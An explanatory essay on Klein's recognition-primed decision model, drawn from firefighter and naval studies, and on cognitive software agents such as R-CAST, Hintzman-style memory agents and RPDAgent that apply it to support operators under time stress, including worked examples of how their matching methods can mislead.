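# Cognitive agents based on naturalistic decision making, and how they support human operators under time stress

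## How experts decide under time stress, and what a cognitive agent is

Naturalistic decision making (NDM) is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, where time is short, information is incomplete and mistakes can have serious consequences. Its best-known result is the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, which the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues drew from interviews with fire officers in 1985. In this model, an expert recognises a situation as familiar, thinks of one workable action, tests it mentally if time allows, and acts. Since the 1990s, researchers have built this model into displays and software agents that help people in naval air defence, military command posts and similar work.

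People in these jobs work under time stress, the strain of having to make decisions faster than they can fully consider them. They can then lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A naval officer who confuses two aircraft on a crowded screen may apply tactics meant for one to the other. Designers who wanted to prevent such errors used studies of people who cope well to decide what help would be useful.

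### The fireground interviews

Classical decision theory grew out of mathematics and game theory, and described how a person should choose among known options. Psychologists then gave students small, well-defined problems to see how far their choices fell short of the theory. *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 1993) observed that decision aids built on this theory had usually disappointed, because operators did not think in the way the aids required and so avoided them. It listed ten features of the settings that interested Klein instead, including time pressure, vague and shifting goals, missing or false information, high stakes and people who know their job. The US Army Research Institute began a research programme in this direction in 1985 and sponsored a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, in 1989. *Accomplishments of Naturalistic Decision Making Research and Applications to Emerging Defense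 Challenges* (Hoffman, 2015) dates the naturalistic decision making (NDM) research community from that workshop.

*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's own training company, ShadowBox Training, describes the first interview in his work with firefighters. The fire chief said the conversation would be short because he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that it was not written down.

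For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then laid the events out on a timeline and went through the decision points, the moments when another course of action was open. The officers rarely saw any alternatives, so the interviewers had to ask what a novice might have been foolish enough to try, and sometimes had to suggest options themselves.

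The researchers found that commanders rarely compared options or reasoned from a particular past fire. They had expected experience to reduce the number of options compared, perhaps to two, and had expected commanders to draw on individual remembered fires often. Instead, officers had attended so many house fires that the individual cases had merged into a general picture of what such a fire looks like and how to respond, which the researchers called a prototype.

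### One fire, step by step

One of the 32 incidents began with a report of a suspected fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke at the front. Further round the building, he found the laundry chute in flames, with fire spreading past the basement ceiling. He judged that the fire was new and climbing a vertical shaft, so he sent crews with hoses to the floors above to attack it from above. The crews reported that the fire had already climbed past them. Back at the front, he saw smoke coming from under the eaves. He pictured how the fire must have reached the fourth floor, hit the ceiling and spread along the corridor towards the street. He called in a second unit, gave up on putting the fire out and ordered a search of the rooms. Everyone escaped, though the fire gutted the building.

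Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, use this fire to distinguish four things a commander gets from recognising a situation. Cues are the features he uses to identify the kind of situation and should watch while it lasts. Goals are what he can reasonably hope to achieve. Expectancies are what should happen next if he has recognised the situation correctly. A course of action is a plan he can carry out in response. All four changed together when the commander changed his mind about the fire.

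| | On finding the chute alight | On seeing smoke at the eaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | How far the fire has risen in the shaft | The front stairway, as the main way out |
| Goals | Put the fire out before it spreads | Get the occupants out |
| Expectancy | Crews can get above the fire in time | The fire may spread too fast for a full evacuation |
| Course of action | Hoses to the lower floors | Stop fighting the fire, search, call a second unit |

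The front stairway became relevant to him only when the goal changed. The expectancy also serves as a check on the other three, since a commander whose crews arrive too late has probably misjudged the fire.

The model covers three forms of decision. In the simplest, a direct match, the commander sees fire in a vertical shaft, knows to attack it from above, and gives the order. He does not consider attacking it from the basement, and since the fire can be contained, he does not evacuate the building.

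When the situation is unclear, an expert has to diagnose it first. Klein describes several ways to do this, two of which recur throughout the literature on agents. Feature matching means comparing current cues with those of past situations to find the best fit. Story building means constructing an explanation of how an unfamiliar situation came about. The commander built a story when he worked backwards from smoke at the eaves to a fire that had travelled up the chute and along the top corridor.

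In the remaining form, the decision maker understands the situation but is unsure about the action. They imagine carrying it out, a step known as mental simulation, and then use it, modify it, or drop it for the next most typical response. The account of the laundry-chute fire doesn't include this step. But if the commander had worried about the front stairway, he might have imagined his crews bringing people down it, realized that smoke would fill it before they finished, and sent a hose team to keep it clear.

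Another commander in the study did rehearse his options mentally. He had to secure a semi-conscious woman lying face down across the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He imagined fitting a standard rescue harness, saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew, and rejected it. He rejected a second standard device for similar reasons, couldn't find a simple way to adapt it, and settled on a belt that firefighters wear on ladders. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

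### Comparing options by expected value

The classical method would treat the laundry-chute fire as a choice from a list. For each action *a* the commander would consider every state *s* the building might be in, estimate the probability of that state, and put a value on the result of taking the action in it. The expected value of the action is the sum over all the states:

EV(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*)

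He would then take the action with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fighting the fire from above is worth 100 if the fire is still low in the shaft and −200 if it has reached the upper floors, while an immediate search is worth 40 and 60 in the same two cases. If the chance that the fire has spread is 10 percent, fighting it scores 70 and searching scores 42. At 30 percent, the scores are 10 and 46, so he would search instead. The two actions score equally when the chance is just under 19 percent.

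The arithmetic is easy, but nearly all of it depends on a probability that the commander can learn only by looking at smoke and listening to his crews. Once he saw the eaves, he hardly needed a calculation. Klein claims more generally that people who have understood a situation usually find the choice of action obvious, so the hard part is assessing the situation. The table of values also requires someone to have listed the actions. In the opening chapter of the 1993 book by Klein and colleagues, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly start such a list for this fire, which includes sending crews to the basement or the roof, starting a search, calling more fire companies, wetting down the roof and protecting the neighbouring buildings. A commander who scores every action has no answer until he has finished, while the fire grows, whereas one who works by recognition always has an action ready.

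The commander cannot be sure that the option he chooses is the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called taking the first option that is good enough "satisficing", and the overpass rescue shows its risk. The ladder belt was made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope tied to her wrists would have held her, but he had not thought of it during the rescue.

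Expected value is still a standard of good choice. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025) treat it as one in their review, *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, but note that people depart from it even when told the probabilities. Klein himself would compare options when time is plentiful, the goals are clear, several parties have a stake, or someone must justify the result. He thinks it is a mistake to pick a nuclear waste site by recognition, or to compare the features of options when an engine fails during take-off.

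### What the field studies counted

Klein and colleagues classified the 156 decision points in the fireground study by how the officer had chosen an action. They attributed 127 of them, or 81 percent, to recognition. In 18 the officer had compared options, and in 11 he had faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. The officers made 78 percent of the decisions in under a minute.

Recognition here includes a few cases in which the officer noticed that something did *not* fit. One officer was directing water at what seemed to be the seat of a house fire, but it had little effect, and the house became very hot and very quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement.

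ShadowBox Training gives a higher figure, 117 of 134, or 87 percent, which excludes a week-long fire at an oil pumping station where the local crews had no comparable experience and eventually called in consultants. In the original table, 12 of the 29 decisions made in other ways came from that fire, although the primer says most of them did.

Later studies found lower shares. The 1993 book by Klein and colleagues collects them:

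| Group | Decision points | Share made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire command teams | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

Part of the drop arose because the researchers included trivial decisions in the first study but only non-routine ones in the second. They also coded a decision as analytical if the person showed any sign of contrasting two options, even if the person soon gave up, which lowers the recognition figures. Even so, Klein's summary that recognition was the more frequent strategy does not hold for the novices or the trainee tank commanders. This fits the model, which is about experts, and means that no one should expect a beginner to decide by recognition.

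The highest figures come from the navy. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced personnel from cruisers with the AEGIS air-defence system and reconstructed 14 real incidents. They identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what was going on rather than what to do. The officers made all 103 assessments by feature matching or story building. They generated 95 percent of the options for action by recognition, and compared several options in only 5 percent of the decisions. If the other 80 decisions were all choices of action, the officers compared options in four of them.

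Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report the split between the two kinds of assessment in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. They used the study in a programme that the navy set up after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. They give 87 percent for feature matching and 12 percent for story building, but they count "information transactions", which are not necessarily decisions. For actions, they give 94 and 6 percent, where the original study has 95 and 5.

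Klein retells an incident from the same line of research that shows what the 12 percent can involve. In 1988 two Iranian F-4 fighters circled ever closer to an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf and locked a fire-control radar on to one of the American ships. The captain would have been justified in shooting. He tried to imagine why a pilot who meant to attack would fly in plain view with his radars on, even while pointing away from the target, and could not find a plausible explanation. Harassment, however, fitted everything he had seen. He warned the pilots by radio, broke the radar lock, prepared to fire if they came within a set distance, and waited until they left. The captain compared two explanations of the pilots' behavior, which the model allows for but a count of compared actions would miss.

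These distinctions matter for a claim repeated in papers on R-CAST, an agent architecture from Pennsylvania State University that builds the RPD model into software that works in teams with people. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2006), in *RPD-Enabled Agents Teaming with Humans for Multi-Context Decision Making*, state that over 95 percent of human decisions conform to the model in various time-stressed situations. Fan, McNeese and colleagues repeat the figure in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*. It probably comes from the naval study, since no other count described here is close to it. However, Kaempf and colleagues counted the action options of experienced officers in one type of control room, across 14 incidents. Among firefighters, engineers and tank crews, the share ranged from 42 to about 80 percent. The evidence supports building an agent around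 recognition for experienced people in familiar kinds of emergencies, but it does not show that nearly all human decisions under time stress work this way.

### The objection to interviews after the event

All or nearly all of these percentages rest on people's accounts of their own thinking, often given months later. An officer who briefly wavered between two plans may recall only the one he carried out, and he would not remember a comparison he made unconsciously. The researchers also had considerable freedom to interpret the data in line with what they were looking for. In the fireground study, they inferred many of the decision points and most of the time-pressure ratings themselves, and they did not formally test whether two coders would classify the same interview in the same way.

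Klein and colleagues conceded that introspection gives no direct access to mental processes, so they arranged the questions to work against their eventual conclusion. Interviewers looked first for deliberation and rule-based calculation, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found neither. Another team member and both principal investigators reviewed each account. In later work, coders agreed 87 to 94 percent of the time. The researchers had expected to find comparisons between options, so their surprise at the result is also some evidence for it.

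In the 1993 book by Klein and colleagues, Klein responds to the objection that officers may compare options unconsciously. He argues that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, so the burden of proof falls on those who say it is. He adds that people can hardly carry out an analytical comparison in less than a minute. These points are fair, but the percentages still measure only what officers were aware of doing. Good agreement between coders doesn't resolve this, because two coders can agree perfectly about an officer's mistaken memory.

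Better support comes from a study that did not rely on recollection. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* page, the model's central claim is that experience lets people produce a plausible option as the first one they consider. Klein reports a study in which chess players of medium strength thought aloud over unfamiliar positions, and the first moves they mentioned were far better than chance. Chess is very different from firefighting, and the study did not measure how often people go on to compare moves. But it does show that the first idea of a moderately skilled person is worth having, which the whole strategy depends on.

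### Cognitive agents, tools and teammates

By 2003 the US Army had written parts of NDM into its field manual on command and control, according to Shattuck and Lewis Miller. They also point out that NDM researchers had concentrated on the people in complex systems and paid little attention to the technology around them. Cognitive agents are one way to fill this gap.

A cognitive agent is software that keeps a model of the situation and reasons over it in steps patterned on human thinking. A smoke alarm is not a cognitive agent because it only reacts to a threshold and has no model of the building. An agent of the kind discussed here would store a record of fires in vertical shafts, listing the cues that mark them, the goal, what should happen next and what to do. Given the crews' message that the fire was already above them, it could detect that an expectancy had failed and look for another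 explanation. Fan and colleagues give their agents these same four elements. Unlike a fire commander, though, an agent has only the cues that someone has put into a form it can use. One officer in the fireground study knew from the spongy feel of a factory roof that the fire was directly beneath him, and the researchers concluded that no description could teach anyone that feeling.

The same reasoning can be built into a tool or a teammate. A tool acts when the operator uses it. The navy display that Morrison and colleagues built is close to a tool, since they wanted it to present information helpfully and leave as much of the deciding as possible to the officers. A teammate has a role, and acts or communicates on its own initiative. Fan and colleagues describe people and agents interacting "as peers", and in their later paper they describe the two as jointly responsible for building a shared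 picture of the situation.

At the laundry-chute fire, a tool would show the commander a plan of the building when he asked for one. A teammate would follow the radio traffic and tell him, unprompted, that the fire had passed the second floor. He would get the news sooner, but he would have to decide whether to believe it while the fire was spreading.

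## How an agent matches a situation to stored experience

Klein's model describes what an expert gets from recognising a situation, but not how a new situation brings the right past experience to mind. Stanard, Hutton and colleagues point out in *A Computational Model of Driver Decision Making at an Intersection* that the model does not specify the store of experience it relies on, or how memory produces the sense that a situation is typical. Programmers have had to supply both. Some agents count how many of each stored experience's cues are present in the current situation, then choose the experience with the highest count. Others compare the situation with every case in memory at once and add up the results. The two methods can produce opposite advice from the same records.

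### Counting satisfied cues

R-CAST matches a situation to stored experience by counting cues. *Extending the Recognition-Primed Decision Model to Support Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2005) describes the agent's four main parts. A knowledge base holds the agent's current beliefs about the world and other agents, along with rules for deriving new facts. Facts in it can expire after a set time, since information such as a position report soon goes out of date. A process manager keeps ready-made plans and records what each one needs and should achieve. A communication manager keeps track of conversations. The recognition module uses the other parts to carry out the steps of Klein's model.

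An experience is a record with four components:

*e* = ⟨*C*, *G*, *E*, *A*⟩

Here *C* is a set of cues, *G* a set of goals, *E* a set of expectancies and *A* a set of plan names. Each cue, goal and expectancy is a statement that the agent can check against its knowledge base. One experience from the team's simulation deals with an enemy moving towards an airport:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Cues | The unit is an enemy; it is moving in a "parallel" pattern; it is heading for the airport |
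| Goals | Faster supply; protect the airport |
| Actions | Plan to protect the airport; plan to retreat to base |
| Expectancies | The unit disappears; its pattern of movement changes |

The expectancies in this sample are slightly odd because they are events that trigger a new decision, rather than signs that the agent has read the situation correctly.

The cues that an agent matches against stored experience are interpretations of simpler data. *On Shared Situation Awareness for Supporting Human Decision-Making Teams* (Fan, Sun and Yen, 2005) distinguishes cues from features, which are elementary readings such as the speed or heading of one vehicle. An agent might infer a cue, such as a unit's pattern of movement, by combining the headings of all the unit's vehicles. If it infers the wrong pattern, the matching step will use that pattern as if it were correct.

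R-CAST groups its experiences into decision spaces, one for each kind of decision, so it does not search all of them every time. Decisions are of the same kind if they require the same knowledge, such as the same set of cues. For example, judging the threat from an approaching aircraft would be one kind, with cues based on its speed, altitude, angle and identification signal. The spaces form a hierarchy because a senior officer's decision often depends on the results of lower-level decisions.

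Given a task, the agent lists the features that seem relevant and picks a space whose experiences together contain cues covering them all. Fan and colleagues concede that listing these features is demanding and that the agent may pick the wrong space. It would then carefully compare the situation with experiences that have little to do with it, so they want agents to be able to recover from this mistake.

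Within the chosen space, the agent checks each experience in turn to see which of its cues the knowledge base confirms, then selects the experience with the most confirmed cues. This rule ignores cues that fail, so it favours experiences with more cues. The agent would choose an experience with four confirmed cues and two false ones over the airport experience with all three of its cues confirmed. Unless someone sets a minimum, it can also select an experience with a single confirmed cue if no other has more.

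The preference for long records can help the agent extend what it is already doing. Fan and colleagues noticed that many of the experiences in their experiments formed chains, in which a later record had all the cues of an earlier one and more, and its plan continued the earlier plan. The two records tie while the extra cues are unknown. Once the agent confirms those cues, it chooses the more detailed record.

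Fan and colleagues tested R-CAST by measuring how well teams performed with its help. This measures the effect of the whole system, and a team could do better even if the agents recognise situations quite differently from an experienced officer.

### Comparing the situation with every stored case

Warwick, McIlwaine and McDermott (2000), in *Uncertainty, Stress and Decision Simulation*, began with an even stricter rule while working with Klein's company on more realistic simulated soldiers for military exercises. They stored each situation as a string of ones and zeros in a row with a suitable action, and the program looked for the row that matched the current situation on every feature. To guarantee a match, they had to enter every possible situation by hand, and many of the pairings of situation and action were arbitrary. Each yes-or-no feature they added to tell situations apart doubled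 the number to enter, so ten features give 1,024 situations and twenty give over a million. They also doubted that people recognise a situation by finding one identical episode, and worried that they had written a rule book in another form.

They found a replacement in a theory of human memory. In *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, Hintzman (1986) set out to explain how people get a general idea from particular examples. In his model, every experience leaves its own trace, even if it repeats an earlier one, and there is no separate store of general ideas. A new situation, which he calls the probe, activates all the traces at once. Their combined response, the echo, mostly reflects what the strongly activated traces have in common.

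This would explain how fire officers formed a prototype of a house fire. An R-CAST experience is closer to a finished prototype, which someone has to create in advance.

Hintzman codes each feature as +1, −1 or 0, which for an agent can stand for present, absent and unknown. The similarity between the probe *P* and trace *i* is

*S*(*i*) = Σ *P*(*j*) × *T*(*i*, *j*) / *N*

where the sum runs over the features *j*, and *N* is the number of features that have a value other than 0 in the probe, the trace or both. Each agreement adds 1 to the sum and each disagreement takes 1 away. Identical cases therefore have a similarity of 1, and exact opposites −1. The activation of the trace is the cube of its similarity:

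*A*(*i*) = *S*(*i*)³

The echo has a value for each feature, which is the sum over all traces of activation times feature value:

*C*(*j*) = Σ *A*(*i*) × *T*(*i*, *j*)

The plain sum of the activations measures how familiar the situation is.

Hintzman cubes each trace's similarity to stop weak matches from outweighing strong ones. Without cubing, four traces with a similarity of 0.2 would count for as much as one with 0.8. Cubing changes these values to 0.008 and 0.512, so it would take 64 of the weaker traces to equal the stronger one. Because the power is odd, similarity also stays negative for traces that resemble the opposite of the present situation.

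The agent retrieves an action from this memory in the same way that Hintzman's model retrieves a face from a name. Hintzman stores each name and face together in one trace, then probes with the name filled in and the face left blank, and the echo supplies the face. Warwick and colleagues store the situation, its expectancies and the action together, and probe with the situation alone. The strength of each action in the echo is the total activation of the traces in which someone took it. In their sample memory, traces with similarities of 0.857 and 0.571 have activations of 1 and 0.296, so Warwick and colleagues seem to have divided by the highest similarity before cubing. This rescales every activation by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of actions.

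The team tried the method on a driver approaching a traffic light. In the version Stanard and colleagues describe, the probe includes the colour of the light, the distance to it, and whether there is cross traffic or a police officer. Each trace also records how well the action turned out, so an action that went badly in similar situations gets a negative score. In one sample cycle, the five possible actions scored 0.9, 0.1, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.

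This driver model was a first attempt. The researchers interviewed six people, two of them novices, and filled in many of the links between cues and actions from their own understanding of driving. They left out goals, so the simulated driver cannot weigh saving time against obeying the law. Tests against human behaviour were still under way when they wrote. Warwick and colleagues had also lacked human data to compare with their model's decisions.

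### Ten near matches against one exact match

Cubing does not guarantee that a few very similar traces will outweigh a larger number of less similar ones, although Warwick and colleagues write that it does. In an invented counterexample, an agent remembers eleven fires and describes each by four features: whether the fire began in the basement, whether it is climbing a shaft, whether people are inside, and whether there is smoke at the eaves. In ten of the fires there was no smoke at the eaves, and crews fought the fire from above. In the eleventh there was smoke at the eaves, and the commander stopped fighting the fire and ordered a search. The agent now meets a fire with all four features present.

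| Stored fires | Action taken | Similarity | Activation of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with smoke at the eaves | Search the building | 4/4 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 without smoke at the eaves | Fight the fire from above | (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.25 |

If the agent sums over all the traces in memory, it recommends fighting the fire, although the only identical case called for a search. If it counts matching cues instead, it finds four for the search and three for fighting the fire, so it picks the search no matter how many ordinary fires are in memory.

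Cubing the similarity raises the number of ordinary fires needed to outweigh the exact match from three to nine. In general, near matches with similarity *s* outweigh an exact match once there are more than 1/*s*³ of them, so at a similarity of 0.8, two are enough.

The echo also contains a value for each feature of the fire. For smoke at the eaves, this value is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so the echo shows no smoke there, although the commander can see it. Hintzman compares the effect to a sour note drowned out in a chorus. He wanted to explain how people abstract a typical case from varied examples, and losing an unusual detail helps with that.

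A fire commander may see what looks like smoke at the eaves. If it is really steam from a neighbour's boiler, ten consistent past fires are a better guide than one. But if it means the fire has reached the top floor, those ten are the wrong fires to learn from. The formula does not distinguish between these cases.

Warwick and colleagues added a check for weak or accidental results. They calculate how often each action would appear if memory paired situations and actions at random. With 100 traces and four possible actions, each action would appear in 25 traces on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. They set a threshold at the upper end of the range expected by chance, scale it by the average similarity of the traces, and treat anything below it as noise. In the example of the eleven fires, with only two possible actions and a 95 percent range, neither action would reach the threshold.

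The agent would then look again under worse conditions. Warwick and colleagues treat an unclear echo as a source of stress, which can narrow the agent's attention to fewer cues and makes its earlier observations fade faster. If time runs out, the agent acts on the most recent echo, even if it is unclear.

### Other models and their human comparisons

*Modeling the Decision Process of a Joint Task Force Commander* (Sokolowski, 2003) describes RPDAgent, a program built to play a senior commander in military exercises. Its recognition step is a keyword search. The user names the kind of decision required, such as where to land troops, and the program looks the name up in its list of experiences. If the name is missing, it reports that it lacks the experience to decide. The user has in effect already recognised the situation, so nearly all of the program's work is judging the options.

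For each possible landing beach, RPDAgent adds up the readings behind each cue. The hydrography score, for instance, combines reefs, water depth, anchorage, tides and currents on a scale from 0 to 10. The program converts this score into one of the labels officers use: unsatisfactory, marginal or satisfactory. A score of 2 falls between two labels, so the program draws a random number and calls the hydrography unsatisfactory 60 percent of the time and marginal the rest. Because of these draws, its choices can vary between runs, much as officers differ from one another.

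RPDAgent checks the beach with the highest total against two goals, accomplishing the mission and limiting casualties, and moves on to the next beach if it cannot satisfy both. Before rejecting a beach, it multiplies the goal scores by a number between 1 and 2 that represents the commander's tolerance of risk. Sokolowski set this number to 2 because a questionnaire suggested that 29 of his 30 officers leaned towards taking risks. In his worked example, the mission goal has a maximum score of 10, and a beach that is marginal on every cue scores 5, which doubling raises to 10. RPDAgent also does not store expectancies, invent new options or learn.

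Sokolowski's model has the most detailed comparison with people of any model here. Thirty officers, 21 American and 9 from allied countries, each made four decisions about an amphibious assault, and Sokolowski ran 200 simulated panels of 30 commanders through the same scenario. When choosing a beach, 21 officers picked Bravo, 4 picked Charlie and 5 picked Delta, while the simulated panels averaged 21.7, 4.0 and 4.3. The officers picked 11 different options across the four decisions. For all 11, the model's average passed a statistical test for being within 20 percent of the human figure, and six also passed at 10 percent.

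Individual panels varied a good deal around the averages, with the number choosing Bravo ranging from 13 to 27. The test used only one scenario, and the officers were not fully independent of the model, because Sokolowski had used their questionnaires to add cues and to extensively rework the cues for the last decision. Matching totals also do not show that the program would agree with any particular officer or reach the decision in the same way.

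Sokolowski also asked five retired generals to distinguish the program's decisions from the officers'. Each general saw 20 sets of four decisions and could answer "human", "computer" or "can't tell". Of the 100 answers, 74 were "can't tell", and 15 of the remaining 26 were correct. He concluded that the decisions probably contained no pattern that would identify the computer. But 26 guesses are too few to rule out that the generals had a moderate ability to identify it, and four choices from short lists gave them little evidence to judge by.

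A medical model provides a closer comparison, because the program and the doctors judged the same cases. *A fuzzy logic-based computational recognition-primed decision model* (Ji, Massanari and colleagues, 2007) describes a program that measures how similar a new case is to stored experiences acquired from experts. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the symptom began soon after the dose" can be partly true. The program and two independent specialists in internal medicine judged how likely it was that the drug cisapride had caused certain adverse effects in 100 hypothetical patients. These patients were based on the records of more than 1,000 real ones. Agreement was good to excellent on weighted kappa, a measure that allows for chance and usually penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

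That supports the matching method for unhurried judgments about a single drug, but the doctors were under far less time stress than people in a command post. Fuzzy cues also add settings to adjust, such as how long after a dose an event still counts, and *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, a systematic review, warns that these could be hard to optimise. Ding and Jiang (2008), in *Recognition-primed decision model used in naval combat simulation*, put similar fuzzy agents into simulated sea battles and report that the agents responded effectively and cooperated. These results measure the agents' performance, so they do not show whether naval officers would have recognised the same situations.

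According to Fan and colleagues, Norling's group at the University of Melbourne wanted an agent to learn from rewards which subtle cues separate one situation from another, and did not address cooperation with people or other agents. The group used belief-desire-intention agents, a common design in which beliefs describe the world, desires are goals and an intention is the plan the agent is carrying out. Sokolowski wrote in 2003 that the group had not yet got this recognition step to work and that their model lacked mental simulation. His criticism is fair, but his own program leaves the recognition step to the user.

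A later agent for evacuating offshore petroleum platforms does learn how much its rules should count. One rule, for example, is that people who attend to an announcement, understand it and know which assembly point it refers to will intend to go there. A learning procedure gives each rule *k* a weight *w*, and the probability of a complete set of facts *x* is

*P*(*x*) = (1/*Z*) × exp(Σ *w*ₖ × *n*ₖ(*x*))

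where *n*ₖ(*x*) is the number of times the rule holds in *x*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Breaking a rule with a positive weight makes an outcome less likely without making it impossible. If the resulting probabilities don't clearly favour one answer, the agent turns to general knowledge, such as the rule that an assembly point with smoke in it is unusable.

The agent's developers used recordings of 17 people who had trained on a virtual platform. They trained the agent on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. In the test cases they describe, the agent headed for the same assembly points as the people. However, they had chosen its cut-off values to match the human results as closely as possible. They had also inferred from the recordings whether people were paying attention to an announcement, for instance by checking whether they slowed down.

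One participant went to the lifeboats in every scenario, whatever the alarm. The agent also went there, but because it had detected smoke coming from the mess hall, the usual assembly point. A test that scored only the destination would count this as a success, even though the two might well have gone to different places if the smoke had been somewhere else.

### Missing cues, equal weights and misleading resemblance

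Suppose nobody has yet looked at the eaves in the example of the eleven fires. The probe now has a 0 for that feature, and every stored fire matches it on the other three. All eleven have a similarity of 0.75, since the unknown feature still counts in *N*, and an activation of about 0.42. The ten ordinary fires together score 4.2, and the fire that needed a search scores 0.42. Warwick and colleagues expected missing information to flatten the echo so that no action stood out. In this case, the wrong action's lead grows from 1.25:1 to 10:1, so the recommendation looks stronger when the agent lacks the only feature that distinguishes the fires.

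Counting handles this case better. If R-CAST had one experience for each kind of fire, the experiences would tie at three confirmed cues, which would show that the agent needed more information. It could then ask a teammate or, in an example from Fan and colleagues, send a helicopter to look. But counting treats an unknown cue the same as a false one, so an experience can rank lower simply because nobody has checked its cues. RPDAgent fills such gaps with a default value chosen by the user. If the default for reefs is "none", an unsurveyed beach will appear safe from reefs.

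The trouble with the ordinary fires comes partly from giving every feature the same weight. The similarity formula can easily include weights:

*S*(*i*) = Σ *w*(*j*) × *P*(*j*) × *T*(*i*, *j*) / Σ *w*(*j*)

Suppose again that the agent's data include the smoke at the eaves, and that this feature has three times the weight of each of the others. An ordinary fire then matches the new one on features with a total weight of 3 and differs on one feature with a weight of 3. Its similarity is 0, so any number of such fires adds nothing to the case for fighting from above. In the design that Fan and colleagues propose, the operator can adjust the cue weights while the agent runs, but an operator under time stress may not have the attention to spare. Fixed weights are not a full solution either, because smoke at the eaves means a great deal when a fire began in the basement and very little when it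 began in the attic.

Even a perfect score means only that two situations agree on the features someone chose to record. At the house fire where the floor collapsed, an agent that recorded only the flames, the smoke and the type of building would have matched it closely to ordinary house fires, and changing the weights would not have helped. The agent could have used the officer's warning signs only if someone had included them, either as cues or as an expectancy that water should reduce the fire.

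## Where the agent's experience comes from

The officer who pulled his crew out before the floor collapsed relied on signs that an ordinary record of a house fire would leave out. A developer who wants an agent to notice such signs can interview people like him, let the agent learn from recorded cases or its own trials, or use a language model, which has been trained on many written accounts of emergencies. The agent can recognise only what this experience covers, and any flaws in the experience carry over to the agent.

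### When experience deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein studied people whose intuition worked. They spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have practiced in it for a long time with feedback good enough to learn from. They thought firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, and stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure in an irregular environment.

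Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor who predicted which hospital patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself. In other cases the feedback never arrives. The cruiser captain who held his fire in 1988 learned that the Iranian fighters would leave. If he had shot them down, he would probably never have found out whether they meant to attack.

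### Interviewing experts

Klein describes the critical decision method, which grew out of the firefighter interviews, as four passes through one incident. The first two, which the fire officers also went through, produce a short account of a non-routine event and then a timeline, which helps to check that the story is consistent. In the third pass, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, what they were trying to achieve, how they would have summed up the situation for someone else, what else they could have done, and what experience helped them. In the fourth, the expert compares their performance with a novice's and points out cues that a novice would have missed or misread.

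Suppose the officer at the house fire answers the question about what he saw and heard like this: "We kept hitting it with water and it didn't die down. It was too hot in there, and too quiet, so I got everyone out." A developer could turn that answer into a new record for a fire beneath the floor:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cues | Water has little effect on the visible fire; the room is hotter than the flames would explain; the fire is quiet |
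| Goal | Protect the crew |
| Expectancy | The room will stay hot however much water the crew uses |
| Course of action | Withdraw the crew, then check for fire below |

The same answer adds an expectancy to the agent's record of an ordinary house fire: the flames should weaken once the crew applies water. But the instruction to check below gives the agent knowledge from hindsight, since the officer did not know at the time that the fire was in the basement.

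The developer then has to put the cues into a form the agent can check. "Too hot" needs a temperature sensor and a threshold, and "didn't die down" needs a time limit. The officer probably can't supply either number. It helps a little to ask one of Klein's standard questions, whether the decision would have changed if a key feature had been different. If the officer says he would have stayed in a cooler room, the developer knows that heat is essential to the record and that the other two cues aren't enough alone.

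Experts often can't say what they know until someone asks about a particular case. Klein reports a 1989 study by Beth Crandall and Roberta Calderwood of nurses who cared for very small premature babies. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed anything, but they put this down to experience or intuition. Questions about specific incidents revealed the cues they relied on, including some that no medical or nursing publication had described. The head of the unit then asked Crandall to teach these cues to the nurses who had supplied them.

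This is a favourable case under Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Infections in such babies produce fairly regular signs, and the nurse learns from later tests and the baby's progress whether she was right. Klein had already warned in 1993 that people who get no feedback on their actions may not develop expertise, and may not remember incidents either, because without an outcome there is no real story to tell. An agent built from interviews with people without feedback would store their guesses in the same format as the nurses' knowledge.

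The interviews take a manageable amount of time. Klein estimates 45 minutes to an hour per incident, so the 32 fires in the original study would take 24 to 32 hours. The work of merging the incidents is harder to estimate. Experts rely mostly on prototypes, but the interviews collect single incidents that were unusual enough to remember. Someone has to decide which details of each incident belong in the general record, and may have to get the routine cases from other sources.

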